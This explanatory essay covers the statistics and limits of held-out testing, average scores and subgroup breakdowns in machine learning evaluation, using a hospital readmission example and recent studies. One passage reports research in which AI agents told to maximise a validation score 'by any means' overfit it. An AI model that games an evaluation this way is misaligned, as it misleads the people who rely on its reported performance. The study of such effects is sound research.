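# The limits of average scores and subgroup breakdowns in testing machine learning models

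## Held-out testing and the case for relying on it

Held-out testing is the usual way to judge a machine learning model. Developers set aside part of their labelled data before training, run the finished model on it, and report how well the outputs match the labels. The result is normally an aggregate metric, a single number such as 92% accuracy that is averaged or pooled over the whole test set. Some developers also report the metric for each subgroup, a part of the data defined by a recorded attribute such as age band or hospital. This is called disaggregated evaluation.

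Almost everyone agrees that a model should be tested on cases outside its training data. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such a test when judging a model, and about what else to consider. The mathematics of the procedure partly answers these questions. It is simple, and gives strong results under narrow conditions.

### The procedure and its metrics

A model here is a function f that takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). Suppose a hospital wants to predict at discharge which patients will return within 30 days. The input is the patient's record, the prediction is yes or no, and the label y records whether the patient returned. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce a loss, a penalty L(y, f(x)) for predicting f(x) when the true label is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. When the prediction is a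 quantity, such as length of stay, developers often use the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

The hospital cares about the average loss over future patients, which University of Edinburgh course notes call the generalization error. Nobody can compute it, because those patients have not arrived yet. The loss on the training data is a poor substitute. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme example of a model that stores every training case and looks up its label. Such a model has perfect training accuracy but may have to guess on anything new. So the hospital keeps back a held-out test set, say 1,000 past patients whose records play no part in training. Developers who want to compare several versions during development usually keep back a further portion, the validation set, and save the test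 set for the end.

To use the score on those 1,000 patients as an estimate for future patients, we must make the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the training cases. Future patients must also come from that distribution.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 came back. A confusion matrix sorts the cases by outcome and prediction:

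| | Model predicts return | Model predicts no return |
|---|---|---|
| Patient returned | 70 true positives | 30 false negatives |
| Patient did not return | 50 false positives | 850 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of answers that were right (920 out of 1,000, or 92%). Precision is the share of alarms that were right (70 out of 120, or 58%). Recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flagged (70%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (64%). *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sorts common metrics by which cells of this matrix affect them. Accuracy depends on the sum of true positives and true negatives, while F1 does not depend on true negatives. If there were 8,500 true negatives instead of 850, accuracy would rise to 99% and F1 would stay at 64%.

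Many models return a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold for an alarm. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not return.

### Why the procedure became standard

Held-out testing requires only a model's predictions, so it works the same way for a short decision rule, a neural network with billions of parameters, or a product whose vendor keeps the design secret. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes it as a game between a Learner and a Verifier. The Learner commits to a classifier, and the Verifier then draws the test examples, counts the errors and computes a bound on the true error rate, without needing to understand or trust the Learner's methods.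 The alternative is to prove in advance that a training method generalises, but according to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the standard guarantees of this kind would require an absurd number of examples for deep neural networks, perhaps trillions. Practitioners therefore certify a model's performance on held-out data after training it.

A shared test set also makes it possible to compare competing methods, which mattered to research funders. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Datasets*, trace the practice to the "funding winter" of the mid-1980s, when agencies had grown wary of a field that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create common speech datasets and graded his contractors on them. The programme's datasets included TIMIT, about five hours of recorded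 sentences from 630 speakers, with a fixed division into training and test data. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online a collection of datasets that became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers adopted it because they could compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Using a public dataset also protects researchers from the suspicion that they contrived inputs to suit their algorithm.

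Comparing methods on the same data can settle questions that argument has left open. Barocas and colleagues recount that researchers proposed matrix factorization for recommending films as early as 1998, but its advantage over older methods became clear only with the Netflix Prize, a contest that ran from 2006 to 2009 and used about 100 million film ratings. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm is now justified largely by whether it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark.

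### The statistical guarantee

Convenience and comparability would matter little if the score were unreliable. The third advantage of held-out testing is a theorem about the score's reliability that holds for any model and any distribution of cases.

Write p for the model's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it is right on a new case, and p̂ for its accuracy on n test cases. If the model is fixed and the cases are independent, each case is like the toss of a coin that lands "right" with probability p. Let Z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any positive number λ, the probability that p̂ exceeds p by at least t satisfies

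P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E[e^(λ(Z − p))])^n ≤ e^(−λnt + nλ²/8)

The left-hand step uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a given multiple of its mean only rarely, and it uses independence, which turns the expectation for n cases into a product of n equal factors. The right-hand step uses the fact that Z lies between 0 and 1. The choice λ = 4t makes the bound smallest and gives e^(−2nt²). The same argument covers an estimate that is too low, and adding the two probabilities yields Hoeffding's inequality:

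P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To get an interval, set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and ln(40) is about 3.69. With 10,000 cases, t is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or 0.0136, so measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy in at least 95% of possible draws of the test set. With the hospital's 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points, so its measured 92% gives a range of 87.7% to 96.3% for true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the difficulty of the task.

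The inequality allows for the worst case, so the interval is usually wider than necessary. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 cases. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula gives a range of 26% to 50% for the true error rate, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 30% to 47%. He recommends the exact method over the common practice of taking two standard deviations either side of the score, which is inaccurate for classifiers with low error rates. After zero errors in 100 cases, this practice gives an error rate of exactly zero, although the data only support a rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

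Metrics other than accuracy need more care. The hospital's recall is computed from only the 100 patients who returned, so its margin is 13.6 points. A measured recall of 70% is therefore compatible with a true recall anywhere from 56% to 84%. The F1 score is not an average over cases, so the inequality does not apply to it directly.

### The conditions, and what reuse does to them

The guarantee requires that the model was fixed before anyone looked at or used the test cases, and that those cases were drawn independently from the distribution in which the model will work. Langford calls independence the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework and gives the example of weather forecasting, where rain on one day makes rain on the next more likely. Hospital data has the same problem if one frail patient accounts for five discharges. If the distribution changes after the test, the guarantee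 does not cover the new one.

Test examples can easily end up in the training data by accident. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures. They relay a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular image benchmark, had duplicates in the training set, and that removing the duplicates cut model performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. The problem has grown with models that train on large crawls of the web. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that evaluators of such models neither know nor control what the training data contained.

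Repeated use of one test set is a subtler breach. Suppose a team scores k models, all fixed in advance. The chance that at least one score is misleading is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the team can keep its overall confidence by replacing δ with δ/k. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, the margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. In practice, though, developers look at one score before designing the next model, so that model depends on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that such adaptive reuse can easily lead to overfitting, in which models fit the peculiarities of the test cases. In an extreme case, a person who can submit any list of yes-or-no predictions and see the exact accuracy can recover all 10,000 labels in about 10,000 submissions, by flipping one prediction at a time and checking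 whether the score rises or falls.

Statisticians therefore advised leaving test data untouched until the end of the analysis. Machine learning researchers instead published theirs online, and popular test sets have been used for tens of thousands of evaluations. This reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or no overfitting after up to a decade of reuse on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, the Netflix data and more than 100 Kaggle competitions, though they caution that most of this evidence concerns classification.

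Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the explanation that successful methods are short to describe, so they can contain little information from the reused data. They had AI research agents develop models on eight datasets while repeatedly consulting a validation set. Fresh agents that had never seen the validation set then rebuilt the models from prompts of 32 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and largely matched the original performance. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. This restriction restores the guarantee, because the possible sequences of answers can be counted. For 50 attempts with at most seven improvements, about 14 million sequences could lead to the last improvement. With 5,000 cases, the margin is still only 4.7 points, because the formula depends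 on the logarithm of the number of sequences. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

A final score can be roughly accurate even when many of the changes that led to it brought no real improvement. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran automated searches of 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and a single evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 cases was used to choose which change to keep. Under existing selection schemes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement, as measured on a separate set of 50,000 cases. The researchers' own scheme returned only the accept-or-reject decision and required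 stronger evidence as the search went on. It accepted no false improvements and finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. Reusing a test set is therefore manageable if people limit what they learn from it. The Netflix Prize used a cruder safeguard of the same sort, with half of the secret ratings used for the public leaderboard and the other half used to determine the winner.

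### How researchers report their tests

Computing a confidence interval takes one line of arithmetic, yet most researchers have left it out. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, and 195 of them evaluated a model. Of these, 175 used i.i.d. test data and 53 used test data from some other distribution; many did both. Only 31 papers reported the statistical significance of differences, and 26 reported error bars of any kind. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, the main vision conference, reported significance.

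Those figures are old, but newer ones are similar. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%, almost exactly the share of the earlier sample that reported significance, although the two reviews cover different kinds of paper. Their sampling figures are more troubling for the guarantee, because only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% consisted entirely of data chosen because it was easy to obtain. An interval around a score on such a collection can be calculated correctly and still not apply to any defined population.

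Medical imaging researchers have the same habits, even though the stakes in their field are clear. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) surveyed all 221 papers on image segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) at the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. Classification papers did somewhat better. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that 12% of those that reported any uncertainty gave confidence intervals.

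Formal requirements on statistical reliability are ahead of the literature. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). The author checklists for two large conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, now include questions about statistical reliability. Yet *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reviewed 257 papers on how to evaluate and found none from 2022 to 2024 that addressed the reliability of statistical tests.

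### Three readings of "test data are the sole basis"

Better statistics would fix much of this, but they would not address the broader assumption, often made in held-out testing, that test data are the only basis for judging a model. People can mean at least three different things by that assumption.

The selection reading is that data alone determine what to test. A tester who follows it scores the model on the whole dataset, or on parts picked out using the records or an algorithm, without using knowledge of the problem to choose them. Barocas and colleagues describe a research culture that treats ignorance of the subject "almost as a virtue". A team with the best Chinese-to-English translation system may mention that none of its members speaks Chinese, as a sign that nobody tailored the method to the language. This is a fair point about bias in building a model, but a weaker reason for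 ignorance in testing one, because a Chinese speaker might know which sentences the model is likely to mistranslate.

On the evidence reading, sampled test data are the only evidence about a model that counts. Dive into Deep Learning comes close to this view when it says that "test sets are all that we really have". The remark is reasonable in context, where it contrasts test sets with mathematical guarantees given before testing. Taken generally, it would exclude as evidence a test case that someone writes to check a stated requirement, and what nurses notice when they use the hospital's model on a ward.

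The verdict reading holds that the measured score settles whether the model is acceptable. Barocas and colleagues report that among benchmark users, a technique that does well on the leaderboard "is considered to speak for itself". That may be enough when the aim is to rank algorithms. Hutchinson and colleagues separate evaluations that aim to find the better learning method from evaluations that aim to predict what a model will do in a particular application. They compare the question "Is this a good model?" with "Is this a good glass?", where the answer depends on the use. A good glass for a toddler is one that will not break, but that is not what makes a glass good for serving wine to one's boss. They also identify six assumptions that lead from understanding a model in its setting to computing its accuracy on a sample, and they point out that evaluation does not have to be quantitative.

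A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A doctor who suspects that the model does badly on patients who go home on a Friday may check this against the test set. She has rejected the selection reading but kept the evidence reading. An engineer may write artificial patient records to see whether the model reacts to a change in a relevant diagnosis, and approve any model that passes 95% of them. He has rejected the evidence reading but still uses a number to decide. A hospital board may look only at sampled data, on slices that an algorithm chose, and then debate whether a recall of 70% is good enough. It has kept both readings but does not let the score settle the decision.

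Hoeffding's inequality supports a limited form of the evidence reading, because a large random sample is very good evidence of how often a model errs in a stable population, and an expert's impression is a poor substitute. It doesn't support the selection reading, because it applies to whichever question someone has chosen to test and gives no basis for choosing one question over another. As for the verdict reading, a larger test set would help the board estimate more exactly how many returning patients the model misses, but not decide how many misses are acceptable.

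## What an average score conceals on the test set

A held-out test on 10,000 cases produces 10,000 results, and an aggregate metric reduces them to one number. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far chance is likely to move that number. But two models with the same score can fail on different cases, and a user may care a great deal which ones. Most of this information is still in the individual results, but the aggregate metric omits it, and would do so even with a perfect random sample.

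### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose the test cases fall into groups. Write w_g for group g's share of the cases and a_g for the model's accuracy within that group. Overall accuracy is then

a = Σ w_g · a_g

Suppose that 95% of the hospital's patients go home after discharge and 5% go to a nursing home, and that two models predict readmission with these accuracies:

| | Home (95%) | Nursing home (5%) | Overall |
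|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Model B | 93.5% | 90% | 93.3% |

Model A has the higher average, although it is wrong about four in ten nursing-home patients and model B is wrong about only one in ten. A's 2.5-point lead on the other patients raises its average by 2.4 points, while its 30-point deficit on nursing-home patients lowers it by only 1.5. Even a model that got every nursing-home patient wrong could score 91.2%. The ranking also depends on the mix of patients. If w is the nursing-home share, the models tie when 30w = 2.5(1 − w), or w = 7.7%. At a hospital with a larger share, model B would have the higher average, even with both models unchanged.

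Often nobody has deliberately chosen the weights in an average score. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes cast between April and July 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The votes covered 53 models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. The researchers also ranked the models separately within 53 topics. The ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this topic, so a company choosing a model for data processing from the overall top 20 would have missed them.

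### Simpson's reversal

Two models that face the same test set share the same weights, so a model that is better in every group must also be better overall. This no longer holds if the models face different mixes of cases. Suppose one vendor tests model C at a hospital where most patients are complex, and another tests model D at a hospital where most are routine:

| | Routine patients | Complex patients | Overall |
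|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 192 of 200 (96%) | 576 of 800 (72%) | 768 of 1,000 (76.8%) |
| Model D | 752 of 800 (94%) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 888 of 1,000 (88.8%) |

Model C is better for both kinds of patient and 12 points worse overall. This is known as Simpson's paradox, or Simpson's reversal, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The gap between the averages splits into two parts:

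a_C − a_D = Σ w_g,C · (a_g,C − a_g,D) + Σ (w_g,C − w_g,D) · a_g,D

Differences in accuracy raise C's overall score by 3.6 points relative to D's, and differences in the mix of patients lower it by 15.6 points. Applying the same weights to both models removes the mix effect. With half the patients routine and half complex, C scores 84% and D 81%. A buyer who knows only the two overall scores cannot make this correction. Even with the group scores, the buyer has to assume that "complex" patients are equally hard to predict at both hospitals.

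If a hospital starts to admit more complex patients, a model's overall accuracy can fall over time even as its accuracy for each kind of patient rises.

### Equal scores and different errors

Simpson's reversal can't occur when two models are tested on the same items, but their average scores still don't show which items each model got right. Let u be the share of items that only the first model gets right, and v the share that only the second gets right. Their accuracies differ by u − v, while exactly one model is right on a share u + v of the items. If both models score 70%, u and v are equal, but u + v could be anything from 0 to 60%.

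In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often pairs of language models with similar accuracy give different answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, the pairs disagreed on 16 to 66% of the questions. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16 to 38%. On GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions, these stronger models disagreed on 17 to 32%.

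These figures count any two different answers, even if both are wrong, so they are an upper limit on u + v. In principle, two models that both score 62% could disagree on 38% of the questions and still be right on exactly the same ones. Yang and Wang describe models that differ in which seven out of ten questions they get right, which is somewhat more than their measure shows.

They make a stronger case about what different errors do to research. Scientists increasingly use language models to label text and then run statistics on the labels. Yang and Wang simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a model reads medical notes and records whether each patient had an adverse reaction. The true effect of a new drug on reactions was 1.0, measured in log-odds. Three simulated annotators led to these estimates:

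| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost as accurate as each other, but their errors depended on which drug the patient had received, so their estimates were wrong in opposite directions.

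Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the human annotators. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, where essay scores from human graders had shown an effect of 0.44. The effect was also positive with all eight models' scores, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) gave a fairly modest estimate, and the highest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this finding, but two of the eight gave the opposite result.

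The eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and Yang and Wang did not match them for benchmark accuracy. The two re-analyses therefore show that the choice of model can change a scientific result, but the evidence that equally accurate models can do this comes from the simulation.

### Changes that cancel out within one model

Gains and losses can also cancel when the same model takes a test twice under slightly different conditions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. They used ten such texts and up to 500 questions per benchmark, and sampled 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without. For question i, the change is

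Δ_i = (chance of a right answer, averaged over the ten texts) − (chance of a right answer without added text)

The mean of Δ_i is the change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the mean of |Δ_i| "instability", and the average loss among the worst-affected 10% of questions "worst-tail degradation". Suppose the chance of a right answer falls from 100% to 50% on two of ten questions, rises from 50% to 100% on two others, and stays the same on the rest. Accuracy does not change, but instability is 20% and worst-tail degradation is 50%.

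Their results on MMLU-Pro for four models that answered without a reasoning step were, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points. Some of this could be luck, because increases and decreases don't cancel when measured as absolute values, so even a perfectly stable model would show some instability in 20 samples. The researchers built artificial experiments from the answers given without added text, measured the instability that chance alone produced, and subtracted it. The figures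 in the table include this correction.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in performance was 0.00, so a tester could not find the fragile questions by reading them. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its performance would change, but barely predicted whether it would improve or worsen.

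Reasoning greatly reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable with low reasoning, although raising the level from medium to high did not further reduce its worst-tail degradation. Models that are allowed to reason should therefore have less of a problem than the table suggests.

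These results also bear on why models disagree. Yang and Wang concluded that the disagreement reflects systematic differences in how models represent information, using data from tests with fixed prompts and no randomness in the choice of answer. Fixing the prompt makes an answer repeatable, but the answer may still depend on irrelevant features of that prompt, so differences in representation may explain less of the disagreement than Yang and Wang suggest.

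A closer look at ordinary test results would reveal the other problems with averages but not this one, because each question appears only once, in one form. Zhang and colleagues had to alter the questions to find it. This is a reason to doubt the evidence reading, according to which only sampled test data count as evidence.

### Harmony, a measure of how representative an average is

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose to report a second number beside accuracy, which they call Harmony. It is meant to be high when the average is a fair summary of performance across a benchmark's subject areas. Since most benchmarks have no agreed list of such areas, they let an algorithm form k groups of questions for which the model predicts similar answers. With w_i and a_i as the share and accuracy of group i, and μ as overall accuracy, they compute

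K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

H = −(1/log k) · Σ p_i log p_i

K_i falls from about 1 for groups near the average to about 0 for groups far from it. The p_i are the groups' shares after this adjustment. H is the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number b sets how far from the average counts as far. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02.

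The researchers computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it differed widely between benchmarks. It also tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low (a correlation of −0.785). Removing questions that were very similar to others usually raised Harmony. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. However, the researchers removed up to half of the questions from low-Harmony benchmarks and as little as 5% from high-Harmony ones, and removing more questions can change a score more.

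Harmony also mixes the balance of the test set with the evenness of the model's performance, and it is a poor guide to how large a gap is. In the hospital example, models A and B both have a Harmony of about 0.08 by the published formula, although the gap between their two groups is 36 points for A and 3.5 for B. Their scores are similar because b grows with the gap. A model with exactly the same accuracy in both groups would reach only 0.29, because the groups are so unequal in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that Harmony depends on both balance and evenness, and recommend it as a complement to results for each subject area. In this example, the two group accuracies are more informative and just as short.

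### The case for averages

The hospital can install only one model, and each model is better in one group, so the group scores alone do not determine which to choose. The hospital also needs a rule for how much each group counts, and the simplest is a weighted average. If future patients arrive in the same 95:5 proportion and every error matters equally (which is a value judgement), model A is the right choice, because among 20,000 patients it would make 1,160 errors and model B would make 1,335.

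An average is also less noisy than the subgroup scores that make it up. In an earlier version of their paper, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared two models on a college physics test. Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% overall and Qwen3-4B 58.8%, but the smaller model did better on special relativity, 71.4% to 57.1%. They present this as a strength that the average obscures. However, the percentages imply that the relativity group had only 14 questions, of which the smaller model got ten right and the larger one eight. A difference of two questions is weak evidence that the smaller model is better at relativity.

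When the weights in an average don't match the intended use, the natural remedy is to change them. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose the topics that matter to them, set a weight for each and see the models ranked accordingly. Ten practitioners tried it and explored how the rankings changed with their priorities. Reweighting addresses much of the criticism based on unequal groups, but it requires results more detailed than a single score and doesn't help with gains and losses that cancel within a group.

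### Publishing the result for each item

Developers could make all of these checks possible by publishing their results item by item. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation depends on this data, and have started a public repository called OpenEval. For each item, they want the question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Yang and Wang could measure disagreement on MMLU-Pro and GPQA only because other researchers had released the models' individual answers.

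Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of about 80% on the same 10,000 items. Someone who knows only the two scores and treats them as independent would estimate the standard error of the difference at 0.57 points. If exactly one model is right on 10% of the items, using the item-level results lowers the standard error to 0.32 points, because items that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference.

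Results on individual questions can also expose faults in the test. Jiang and colleagues point to psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, where test developers routinely check how each question works before using it. If models that do well on the rest of a test tend to fail one particular question, its answer key may be wrong. Results on individual questions can also help explain a rising average. Scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, have risen over the years, but the averages alone do not show whether models became more capable or had seen the questions in training.

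Published test questions can leak into training data, and a hospital cannot post its patients' records. In such cases, a developer can withhold the content and release only each item's score and group. Readers can then recalculate the average for a different mix of patients or count the cases on which two models differ, but they cannot check whether a label was wrong.

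## Whether high scores carry over to new settings

A hospital that buys a readmission model usually has to rely on a score from somewhere else. The vendor tested the model on other hospitals' patients, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees nothing once patients come from a different distribution. Two things might still carry over. The score might stay about the same, or it might fall by a similar amount for every model, so that the best model on the vendor's test is still the best one to buy. The evidence for stable rankings is much better than the evidence for stable scores, though it comes mostly from photographs. (The settings discussed here differ from the outset. Changes that a model's own use brings about are a separate problem.)

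### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning models on its test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked what the resulting scores were worth by building a second test set in the same way as the first. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. They paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object, using the original instructions, and then ran a decade's worth of models on 10,000 of the new images. Some of the results were:

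| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. A straight line fits the results well:

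new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Since the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning on the old images caused the drop, because the later, most heavily tuned models would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have lowered every model's score by the same amount. Chance explains only about one point of difference in either direction.

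Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the test set, based on the share of crowd workers who had picked each photograph as an example of its category. The average share was 73% in the version they considered closest to the original, 85% in another and 93% in the third. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the 14-point difference was about as large as the range of accuracy among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. How people choose the test images therefore affects accuracy heavily but affects the ranking of models much less, since a straight line fitted the relationship between original and new scores in all three versions.

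### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while rankings hold. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

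accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to the accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. If each classifier's transformed accuracy on one test set is plotted against its transformed accuracy on another, the points therefore lie on a straight line. Suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the first set then gets 68.7% on the second, and one with 90% gets 82.3%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, and the ranking can't change because the model assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

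In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on held-out data from its training distribution and on data from elsewhere. They then fitted a straight line relating the two scores. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.996 for the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in later years. Training a model for longer or on more data from the same source moved it along the same line.

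The most important exception for a hospital was Camelyon17, a dataset of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan the slides. Among models that were right on 95% of held-out images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The fit was also weak (0.54) for models trained from scratch to recognise animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simplified case, that a line appears when the direction of the shift does not depend on the models, but someone who knows the models can choose a shift that breaks the line. Pretraining on other data can also move models off the line, so these results are a weaker guide to today's models, many of which learn from large crawls of the web.

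### Equal scores and different behaviour

The line relates models of very different quality, but a buyer often has to choose between finalists with nearly the same score, and the evidence for that choice is less encouraging. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Such a procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

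Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let β be the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day at the start, and D the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two models fit the early data equally well, and no held-out sample from those weeks could distinguish them. But under the standard equations, the first model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%.

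D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting values. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary images, on images with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

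| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet photographs | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on damaged ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. But the large differences appeared on images so badly damaged that all the networks did poorly, and the differences on the ObjectNet test set were small.

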